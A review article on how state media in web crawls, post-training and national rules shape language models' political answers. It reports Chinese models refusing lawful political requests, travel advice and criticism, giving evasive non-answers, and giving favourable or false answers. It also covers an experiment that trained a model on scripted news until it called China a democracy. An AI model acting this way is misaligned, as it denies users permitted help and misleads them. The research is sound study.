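Many developers start with Common Crawl, a free archive that held more than 250 billion web pages by February 2024. Text gets from a website into a model in roughly three steps:

1. A program called a crawler downloads pages from a long list of addresses.
2. Researchers sort the pages by language, discard low-quality text and remove duplicates.
3. Developers decide how much text to use from each language and source, and pretrain the model on it.

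A single publisher can have much more influence on the training data in a language with little text online. A publisher with 10,000 articles hardly affects the mix in a language with 600 million pages, but it supplies 5% of the text in a language with 200,000 pages.

Training data also depends on which articles are openly available, because crawlers usually can't read articles behind a paywall and publishers can disallow crawling of their sites. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *State media control influences large language models* that state-owned outlets often leave their articles free, perhaps because they haven't faced the financial pressure that commercial newspapers have. The New York Times, by contrast, has sued to stop AI companies from using its articles.

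Suppose most pages in some language praise the government's handling of the economy. There are several possible reasons:

- Most people who speak the language approve of it.
- The government writes or orders much of the text, and removes criticism.
- Critics are free to write, but they have less money or worse internet access, or they publish behind a paywall.

A model would learn much the same thing from the pages in each case, but its praise would reflect the public's values only in the first. The reasons can also be hard to separate, because people who grow up with state media may come to share its views. This may partly explain why East Germans still wanted more state responsibility than West Germans long after reunification.

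### How much state media is in the crawls?

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched two large collections of crawled text, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, for pages from state media websites. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages. About half are repeat copies, because FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. The repeats belong in the count because training a model on the whole collection would include them.

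"State media" here includes public broadcasters such as the BBC. The researchers took their labels from State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets on funding, ownership and editorial control. They reduced its seven categories to two, "controlled" and "independent". In the English crawls, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

This sounds as if controlled outlets have flooded the English web, but state media as a whole is a tiny part of it. Multiplying the shares gives a different picture:

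| Share of English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | about 0.14% | about 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | about 0.22% | about 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of the whole crawl rose only slightly between these two dates, while independent public media almost disappeared from it. The number of controlled pages suddenly more than doubled in late 2016. In 2024 the number of independent pages suddenly fell to a fraction of its earlier level, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking crawlers. When a broadcaster blocks crawlers to protect its work, it also increases its state-controlled rivals' share of the remaining news text.

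The 93% figure also depends on how the researchers labelled American outlets. They applied the 2025 labels to every year, and in 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. The United States has more English state media pages than any other country, and 58% of its pages now count as controlled. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%. That increase is still large, but the controlled category includes outlets from governments that disagree on most issues.

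In some smaller languages, state media makes up much more of the text:

| Language | State media's share of all pages | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 59% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 63% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 60% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 3% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 75% |

For Uyghur and Belarusian, nearly all the remaining pages come from outlets with no label. The Uyghur collection has only 166,000 pages, compared with 636 million in Chinese, so about 30,000 state media pages make up 17.8% of it. These pages may not all express the Chinese government's view, because the controlled group also includes Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds.

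Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, has a high share of state media without political control. Its state media pages all come from independent broadcasters, which have the money to publish in a standard that few others use. What a model learns about politics from Nynorsk text may therefore depend heavily on one kind of institution, even though Norway has one of the freest presses in the world.

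### Official wording on other people's websites

Counting pages on state media websites misses official text that appears elsewhere. Waight and colleagues looked for the text itself, using two collections of what they call state-coordinated media, meaning news that the Chinese state has scripted or selected. One contains about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had linked to scripts from the central government. The other has about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying Xi Jinping's political thought.

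They compared these with 189 million Chinese pages in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. For each pair of documents, they measured how many sequences of five words the two had in common. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the measure is

similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in A × sequences in B).

If two documents have 500 sequences each and share 100, their similarity is 100/√(500 × 500) = 0.2, the lowest score that counted as a match. To check this threshold, two research assistants read a sample of pairs. One judged that 86% of the pairs just above the threshold involved copying, either between the two documents or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

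About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the name. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the average rate. A model's Chinese training text about Chinese leaders therefore contains official wording much more often than the overall figure suggests.

Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) reports that scripted news was 41 times as common in the data as Chinese Wikipedia entries. That comparison is somewhat uneven, because it counts copied state wording on any website but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When Waight and colleagues searched for copied Wikipedia text the same way, state-coordinated text was about 12 times as common.

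Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news websites. This probably explains most of the difference between the 1.64% here and the 0.2% that Li and colleagues found for Chinese, since 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%. The two teams used different datasets, so the close agreement may be partly luck. Still, a developer who removed every known state outlet would leave most of the official wording in place.

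The other matching pages came from all over the web. The ten websites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer, and one for reading fiction. Most of the pages shared only some passages with a state article. The researchers think standard official phrases have spread across the Chinese internet, often without a direct order. A company may repeat such a phrase because its managers agree with it, because it seems prudent, or because everyone writes that way, so finding it on a private website is weak evidence of what people there believe.

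Matching also can't detect censorship. If a censor deletes a critical article before the crawler reaches it, the remaining text becomes more favourable to the government but contains no additional official wording.

### Phrases that models know by heart

The makers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it in what the models write. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 that were typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. A phrase counted as memorised if changing fewer than 40% of the characters would turn the continuation into the real ending.

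The GPT and Claude models tested had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. Many state phrases are political formulas, such as a sentence that starts with Xi Jinping's "Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era" and continues with numbered slogans.

If a phrase can only end in one way, a model might complete it without having memorised it. The researchers therefore checked how varied the endings were in a sample of 9.5 million pages. Only 6% of the state openings always had the same ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess. This is good evidence that this wording appeared many times in the models' training data, but it doesn't show whether it came from state newspapers or from other websites that had copied it.

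*Memorization Evidence*, part of the team's follow-up on 2026 models, reports that newer and larger models complete more of the phrases. Some of the increase may come from a change in the test. The team told only the newer models to continue the text without comment, because some of them would otherwise have discussed the phrase instead of finishing it.

### Training a model on scripted news

To find out whether this kind of text changes a model's answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a model from Meta whose parameters are public. They chose the version with 13 billion parameters, which had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three sets of Chinese text:

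- news that the government had scripted
- other news from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted news by topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, without any that overlapped with state-coordinated media

The researchers then gave each copy the same short post-training in English, so that it could answer questions, and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training. The win rate is the share of questions on which the further-trained copy gave the more favourable answer, so 50% would mean no change.

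After only 6,400 scripted articles, the win rate was almost 80%. The other two sets also raised it above 50%, but by less. After 64,000 documents, the copies answered the question "Is China an autocracy?" in these ways:

| Further training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid political system |
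| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

The most important finding is that scripted news articles had a stronger effect than the other news articles, even though both kinds came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar topics. Chinese vocabulary or a greater amount of news about China can't easily explain this difference. The effect of ordinary web pages is more ambiguous because it could reflect what Chinese internet users think, what censors have removed, or official phrases that the matching missed.

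Training on scripted news changed the answers less when the researchers asked in English. The effect carried over most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, and less to Korean. Models split text into small pieces called tokens, and these languages share more tokens with simplified Chinese than English does.

A win rate of 80% means that a copy of the model gave more favourable answers about China on four questions out of five, but it doesn't show how much more favourable they were. The experiment exaggerates the effect that the scripted news would have in normal pretraining, because the model was trained on it last, and recent text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be mixed with trillions of other words.

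The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, a newer model. The effect was weaker when they did the post-training in Chinese instead of English, which suggests that developers can partly counteract what a model has learned from state media.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English, because models draw more heavily on text in the language of the question. To test this, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated each pair of answers into one language to hide which had been written in Chinese, and nine research assistants judged which answer was more favourable to the Chinese side.

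The assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China, but 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions. This control shows that GPT-3.5 was not simply more polite in Chinese.

The team then widened the comparison by using models as judges. Within each company's pair of models, the larger one had the bigger gap between languages. GPT-4o gave the more favourable answer in Chinese 84% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-3.5, and Claude Opus did so 88% of the time, compared with 69% for Claude Sonnet. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

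Researchers' questions may differ from those users ask, so the team repeated the test with 822 messages that users had sent to ChatGPT and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all of which mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model again tended to be more favourable in Chinese.

The researchers estimate that only about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in their ChatGPT data began with Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, nearly half were requests for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and 30% were requests for information or an opinion. The writing may matter more than the answers to direct questions, because other people could read it without knowing that a model wrote it.

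### Press freedom in 37 countries

China could be a special case, so the researchers extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. This rule leaves out most of the Arabic- and Spanish-speaking world, but it makes it more likely that text in a language reflects one country's media. For each country, they asked four models about 134 questions on its leaders, institutions and political system, in English and in the national language. They compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

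The answer in the national language was more often the more favourable one, compared with the answer in English, in countries with a less free press. In the countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Estonia, answers in the two languages were similar or the national-language answers were slightly more critical. Critical journalism in those languages might explain this. The pattern held with other measures of media freedom, and mostly held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the reference language.

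Models often write worse in less common languages, and weaker answers might also be blander and more positive. To test this, the researchers asked models about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. If blandness were the cause, answers about the United States should also have been more favourable in the languages of countries with less press freedom, but generally they were not. Answers about China were slightly more favourable in those languages.

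Public opinion is a more serious alternative explanation, because people in countries with less press freedom might really think more highly of their governments and write accordingly. The 37-country comparison can't show whether favourable writing comes from sincere approval, state publishing or fear of criticising the government. Comparing the models' answers with anonymous surveys, or with emigrants' writing in the same language, would help distinguish these causes.

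The evidence for the influence of state media is strongest for China, where the researchers traced text from official scripts to training data and showed that it changes a model's answers. They acknowledge that even there, nobody can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without text from a controlled press. Their estimate of how much training text the Chinese state affects is probably too low, because they captured only some of its direct influence on the media and almost none of its indirect influence.

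### Do 2026 models show the same pattern?

The four models in the 37-country test were old when the study appeared in May 2026, so the team repeated its main tests on newer ones. *Cross-National Audit* covers nine, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and again finds more favourable answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* calls the pattern for GPT-5.5 "unmistakable".

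The newer tests leave out any question that a model refused to answer in either language, whereas the original study kept refusals in. This makes little difference for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%. Its results cover only the questions it answered in both languages, which may exclude the most sensitive ones.

Comparing a model's answers across languages can miss a bias that appears in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro is so favourable to China in both Chinese and English that the gap between them is small. By that measure, it would seem less affected than an American model that is mildly favourable in Chinese and critical in English. In the original study, an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, gave a more favourable answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions.

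*Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models in the same language as well. It treats nine models in two languages as 18 competitors and gives each a strength, so that

probability that A's answer is more favourable than B's = *a* / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the strengths of A and B. If DeepSeek in English had a strength of 3 and another model in English had a strength of 1, DeepSeek would win 75% of their comparisons. This Bradley–Terry method, which also works for ranking chess players, puts every model and language on one scale, so a model that is equally favourable in both languages still stands out.

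A high position on this scale doesn't show where the favourable answers come from. They could come from training data or from post-training under Chinese rules. American models could have the reverse problem. If a company translated every question into English before answering it, the language gap would disappear, but state media would remain in the training data.

### When a model looks up state media

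State media can also reach a model after training, through the documents that many chatbots look up before they answer. Which documents exist depends on who can afford to publish. In a comparison of Russian-controlled and Ukrainian-controlled outlets, Li and colleagues found about 216,000 distinct English articles from Russia and 4,000 from Ukraine. The counts in their own languages were much closer, at 31,000 and 18,000. These counts don't measure what Russians, Ukrainians or English speakers think, but they do affect what a search finds. Someone who searched these articles in English would mostly find the Russian account, in which Crimea "rejoined" Russia, rather than the Ukrainian one, in which Russia annexed it.

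To measure the effect on answers, the researchers used 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. They asked four models, in English and in the claimants' languages, to choose which country each territory belongs to. Before answering, the models could read articles that the researchers' system had found. In one version, the system found only articles from Russian outlets when the question was in Russian. In another, it searched the state media of all the claimants together.

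They measured bias as

bias = (*C* − *N*) / *N*,

where *C* is how often answers match Wikipedia when the question is in the language of the country that controls the territory, and *N* is the same figure for the other claimants' languages. If *C* is 80% and *N* is 40%, the bias is 100%, because answers in the controlling country's language match twice as often.

When the system searched only one country's outlets, the models' answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with the country's English-language articles, which are mostly for foreign readers. With these, the bias exceeded 100% for two of the four models, Llama 3.1 and Command-R. The English articles may be more one-sided than those for readers at home, or the models may be more easily swayed by English text, but the experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

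Searching all the claimants' media together made answers more consistent across languages, but the answers agreed with Wikipedia less often than in any other version of the experiment. The researchers call agreement with Wikipedia "factuality", which is questionable for disputed territories, though it provides a fixed standard. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment with newer ones, which may be better at recognising that a source represents a government.

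## How developers' choices and national rules shape political answers

A base model could continue a text about a protest in many ways. Post-training makes some of these continuations far more likely than others. Companies choose which ones to favour, and they have to please customers and obey laws. Researchers who compared models before and after post-training found that national leanings often appear or grow during it. Chinese models also refuse many more questions about Chinese politics than American models do, as one would expect from China's rules. But Chinese models differ so much from one another that the rules can't be the whole explanation.

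### Four ways to shape an answer

Suppose a user asks whether the government should ban strikes by hospital staff. Developers can influence the reply in four main ways:

- **Example answers.** Developers call training on these supervised fine-tuning. If the examples about strikes always give both sides, the model will probably do the same for hospitals, even if no example mentions them.
- **Preference ratings.** If raters prefer cautious answers to blunt ones, the model becomes more cautious.
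- **Written principles.** The developer writes down rules, such as not taking sides on disputed political questions, and a model uses them to grade or rewrite answers.
- **Refusal rules.** These determine which requests the model declines. Many services also run a separate filter that blocks certain words in the question or the answer.

Ratings can turn a small majority among the raters into near-unanimity in the model. Say the model starts out supporting a ban (answer A) and opposing it (answer B) equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A. A second program, the reward model, learns a score *r* for each answer so that

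probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

For 60%, the difference between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developer then trains the model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started. In the standard version of the method, the ideal result is

new odds of A = old odds of A × e^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/β),

where a smaller β lets the model move further. If β is 0.1, the odds rise from 1 to about 58, and the model supports a ban in 98% of its replies. Real training rarely reaches this ideal, but it pushes in the same direction. The view of 40% of the raters has almost disappeared, although nobody decided to remove it.

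A company can state its aim openly in written principles. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic wants its Claude models to be politically "even-handed" and reported a score of 94% on its own test. The score measures how well a model meets the company's idea of balance, which people in another country may not share.

### Models before and after post-training

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, wrote 1,320 questions about culture that don't specify a place, and translated them into 24 languages. One question is about which political protests are common, and includes an instruction to choose the place. Eight widely used models usually picked a country where the language of the question is official. Otherwise they favoured Japan and the United States. In the answers about politics, Japan was less prominent and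 China stood out.

To find out when this preference arises, the researchers compared base models with their post-trained versions, in English only. The most useful case is OLMo, a family of models whose developer also publishes the versions in between. This table shows how evenly the answers were spread over countries, from 0 (always the same country) to 1 (perfectly even):

| Model | Base | After example answers | Final version |
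|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Nearly all the change happened when the model was trained on example answers, and later training reversed little of it. Evenness also fell in seven of the eight other models, which came from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba. Most of the final versions named more countries than their base models but repeated a few of them more often. *Location Not Found* (2026) likewise finds that post-trained models favour the United States more than their base versions do. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) reports that explicit references to culture become much rarer in post-training data, because developers concentrate on reasoning, mathematics and code. This is one possible reason for the change, since the few examples that do mention a place may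 then have a large influence.

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked models to take sides between countries, which is closer to expressing a political opinion than choosing Japan as an example is. In one of their 79 scenarios, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and the model has to choose which of the two countries acted more justifiably. The researchers also swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted *less* justifiably. For their main results, they kept only the 31 scenarios in which models' choices usually reversed when the question did, as they should.

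They tested seven pairs of base and post-trained models. The score below is the natural logarithm of the odds that a model favours China over another country, so 0 is neutral and +2.91 means odds of about 18 to 1:

| Chinese model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

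The three Western models all moved away from China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. In total, six of the seven models moved in the direction expected from their developer's home region. With so few models, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight, so the general pattern is uncertain, though the change in Qwen is not. Its answers even favoured an invented country called Zhaodong over one called Bretherland, and an instruction to answer neutrally reduced its lean by only about half.

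The paper's title still overstates the findings. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a forced choice may not reveal leanings a base model already has. Waight and colleagues changed a model's answers about China by giving it more Chinese news in pretraining while keeping post-training the same, so pretraining can matter too. Bladon and Bent's results also don't show which part of post-training changed Qwen, or whether Alibaba intended the change. All the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

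### How models describe political figures

People seldom ask a chatbot to judge an airspace dispute. They are more likely to ask who somebody is, and Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, built their test around that. It has two steps:

1. Ask a model to describe a person, such as Edward Snowden, without mentioning politics.
2. In a new conversation, show the same model its description and ask how positive it is, on a five-point scale.

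They did this for 3,991 people and 19 models in late 2024, using whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. They also tagged each person with political positions, such as support for human rights or for nationalisation, and averaged the scores for each tag. They then subtracted the average across models, so the results compare how favourable the models are but can't show whether any model is too favourable.

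Western models rated people associated with equality, minority groups, peace and human rights relatively favourably. Russian models gave higher ratings to people known for traditional morality or nationalisation. The Arabic models, Jais and Silma, differed most from the rest and rated people associated with equality and human rights relatively unfavourably. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. That comparison changes the language as well as the developer, and *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* finds that language has the larger effect on China-related issues.

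Models from the same country also disagreed. Among American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people associated with progressive causes, such as inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people who supported sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan to those who supported central planning. The two also took opposite sides on whether to support the United States and Europe or China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was aiming at Chinese users and Alibaba at an international market.

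The method avoids the artificiality of a questionnaire, but each score depends on both how a model writes and how it rates its own writing. A model that rates neutral descriptions as "positive" would appear to favour everyone, though subtracting averages partly corrects this. All 19 models are now old, so individual companies' positions may have changed.

### China's rules on political content

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They apply to any generative AI service that a company, Chinese or foreign, offers to the public in China. Article 4 requires services to uphold "socialist core values", an official list that includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom. It also bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability.

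China requires companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with its Cyberspace Administration before launching services that could influence public opinion. By November 2025, companies had done so for 611 services and 306 apps, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Slovak think tank CEIAS.

A technical standard from February 2024 turned these principles into pass marks. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, describe three tests:

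- At least 90% of a sample of the model's ordinary answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5% of the questions it is supposed to answer.

The second and third tests must have at least 300 questions each, so a company that uses the minimum needs 285 refusals in one and is allowed at most 15 in the other. A model that refused everything political could fail, so developers have to teach it which questions to refuse. They have some freedom because, according to CEIAS, they probably write the harmless questions themselves. A model could therefore pass and still refuse many harmless questions on related topics.

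The standard also covers training text. Developers must reject a source if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful, and they can't use material that China blocks, such as Wikipedia. Chinese law can therefore affect pretraining as well as post-training. A national standard replaced this one in November 2025.

Companies have commercial reasons for caution too. In October 2023, iFlytek's share price fell by nearly 10% after its model described Mao Zedong as "narrow-minded" and "intolerant".

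### Refusals, short answers and errors

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They chose subjects that Chinese censors had removed from social media, that Human Rights Watch had reported on, or that had a blocked page on Chinese Wikipedia.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even with refusals left out.

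Accuracy differed less between the Chinese and American models. An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts, which for Gao Yu were that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. Between 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% of the American models'. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

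Censored training text could explain some of this. If it explained most of it, Chinese models should refuse much less often in English, but the difference between languages was small compared with the difference between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu also found that the Chinese models refused far fewer questions on 30 less sensitive topics, which people in China can discuss or look up, so the refusals weren't simply due to general caution or poor design. This second check leaves some doubt about the role of training text, because Chinese text is also scarce on the topics that censors suppress. But a lack of text should lead to uninformed answers rather than refusals.

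ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study from before the 2023 measures. This fits the idea that the measures increased refusals, but it is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain the difference. Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

Restrictions can also affect people who have no interest in politics. DeepSeek refused the researchers' request for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao.

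### Changing only the country or the activity

A high refusal rate doesn't reveal what a model is avoiding. In September 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested this by changing one feature of a request at a time. All the requests concerned lawful, nonviolent political activity. In one set, only the names of the cities and the government changed:

| Developers | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
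|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% refused | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% refused | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted the names of Chinese cities, it declined to help and pointed the user to official channels. General caution can't explain the difference, because the activity was the same.

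The researchers also varied whether a request only expressed an opinion or asked for help in organising other people. Earlier research on Chinese social media, by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, had found that censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that might bring people together. The Chinese models' refusals partly followed this pattern:

| Request | Expresses an opinion | Organises other people |
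|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% refused | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% refused | 65.7% |

Across the rows, organising added 30.1 and 24.0 percentage points to the refusal rate, an average of about 27. Down the columns, opposing the government added 18.1 and 12.0 points, an average of about 15. Someone who wanted to organise a rally *for* the government was therefore more likely to be refused than someone who only wanted to criticise it. For activities with no political content, organising added only 8 points.

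The models were still stricter than the censors in the earlier research, refusing 42% of requests that merely criticised the government. Yet when the researchers asked three of the models to classify such requests instead of fulfilling them, the models correctly labelled 95% as not organising anyone. One explanation for the extra refusals is that a company risks punishment if its model produces forbidden content but loses little if it refuses acceptable requests.

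Counting only open refusals can also understate the restriction, because some answers avoid helping without openly refusing. These made up 23% of the answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

The American models showed both patterns more weakly, refusing 15.0% of requests to organise people and 0.5% of those that only expressed an opinion. Chinese law is unlikely to explain this. The models may treat organising in China as dangerous for the user, or may have learned from text that describes it as forbidden.

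### Differences among Chinese models

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, October 2026), a study from the testing company Vals AI, reported more mixed results. Ozerov asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of open questions on sensitive subjects. An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, sided with government authority, or described the Chinese government in terms that a Western liberal democrat would consider positive.

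The Chinese models varied widely. GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and listed the main documented areas of violation. MiMo V2.6 Pro ranked as less pro-China than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer. The other recent Chinese models rarely refused, but many endorsed official positions.

Ozerov mostly asked questions, while Liu and colleagues asked for help with political activity. This may explain why their results seem to conflict even though both studies included Qwen3.8 Max. A model can answer a question about Taiwan by repeating the official position. If a user wants help with a petition, there may be no official answer to repeat, so refusing is the easier way to comply with national rules.

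CEIAS found similar variety when it asked four Chinese models about 36 other countries and Taiwan. On sensitive topics, Kimi K2.5 switched to official Chinese messages in about a third of its English answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 did this much less often. But when the question was about a foreign country's policy on Taiwan, all four failed often, from 42% of the time for GLM to 86% for Qwen. The companies seem to treat Taiwan as non-negotiable and to decide more for themselves on other topics. The figures are rough because another model scored the answers, each question ran only once per language, and the service used to access the models may have added its own instructions.

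People outside AI companies normally cannot read the companies' post-training rules. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3, when asked about its guidelines, listed instructions to focus on China's achievements and to stay "neutral and objective" about other countries. Models can invent such descriptions, so this is weak evidence of what Alibaba wrote.

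### The American order on neutrality

The United States has a much narrower rule. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. Under its two principles, models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should be neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas". The order's main example of such a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion.

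Under the second principle, developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. A company can comply by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. If the company breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the company for removing the model.

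China's measures determine what any AI service offered to the public may produce, whereas the American order applies only to models sold to the government, so companies can sell a different model to everyone else. The order could still affect ordinary users, because a company may find it cheaper to adjust one model for all its customers than to maintain a second one for the government.

Buyl and colleagues argue that people's idea of neutrality depends on their culture and ideology, and that governments could abuse a requirement to be neutral. The order illustrates this danger by singling out ideas from one side of American politics. But its disclosure option is close to the alternative Buyl and colleagues recommend, which is to make companies reveal the choices that affect a model's politics.

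### When companies build on another country's model

Many companies build their models by downloading one whose parameters are public, continuing its pretraining on text in their own language, and then doing their own post-training. The downloaded model includes anything the original developer trained into the parameters, but not the filters on that developer's website.

Ito and Takaguchi tested whether Chinese restrictions survive this process in Japan, where they counted 19 models that six companies had built on Qwen or DeepSeek. They used 300 questions on subversion, national security and national unity from a practice test that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published. A reply counted as evasive if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot answer" or "As an AI language model":

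| Models | Evasive replies | Out of 300 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 17 Chinese | 40.7% | about 122 |
| 4 Japanese, built on Qwen | 11.7% | about 35 |
| 4 Western (Llama) | 5.8% | about 17 |

The 17 Chinese models came from several companies, so the first two rows don't measure the effect of Japanese retraining alone. But Ito and Takaguchi's Japanese-language paper also reports much less evasion in four Japanese-retrained models than in the Chinese models they were built on, though some traces remained. The researchers asked their questions in simplified Chinese and expect these traces to have little effect when people use the models in Japanese. Counting phrases would also miss a fluent answer that gives the official position. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen were less pro-China than the original, although the original's pro-China positions still appeared at times.

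American developers' choices can also shape Chinese models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese laboratories first built on Meta's Llama. Models built this way may have learned much of what they know from text that Meta selected.

### Why a model's country of origin can't isolate one cause

The label "Chinese" covers several things that could each change a model's answers. The developer has to follow Chinese law, probably uses more Chinese text, may employ Chinese raters, and wants to please particular customers. These factors also affect one another. The law restricts which text the developer can use, and a company that sells abroad may apply the law differently from one that sells only at home. Companies also help write the rules. Alibaba, Huawei and Baichuan were among the organisations that drafted the 2024 standard.

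Each kind of comparison holds some of these factors constant and leaves others mixed together:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models | The question | Law, training text, raters, company policy, customers |
| Two Chinese models | The national rules | Training text, raters, company policy, customers |
| A base model and its post-trained version | The pretraining text | Example answers, ratings, principles, refusal rules |
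| One model, with the country's name changed | The model and the activity | How the model came to treat the countries differently |

The first comparison also depends on which models researchers choose. Liu and colleagues compared how often Chinese and American models refused harmful requests, some political and some not. The gap between the two groups was 18 points larger for political requests, but it vanished when they left out two of the four American models.

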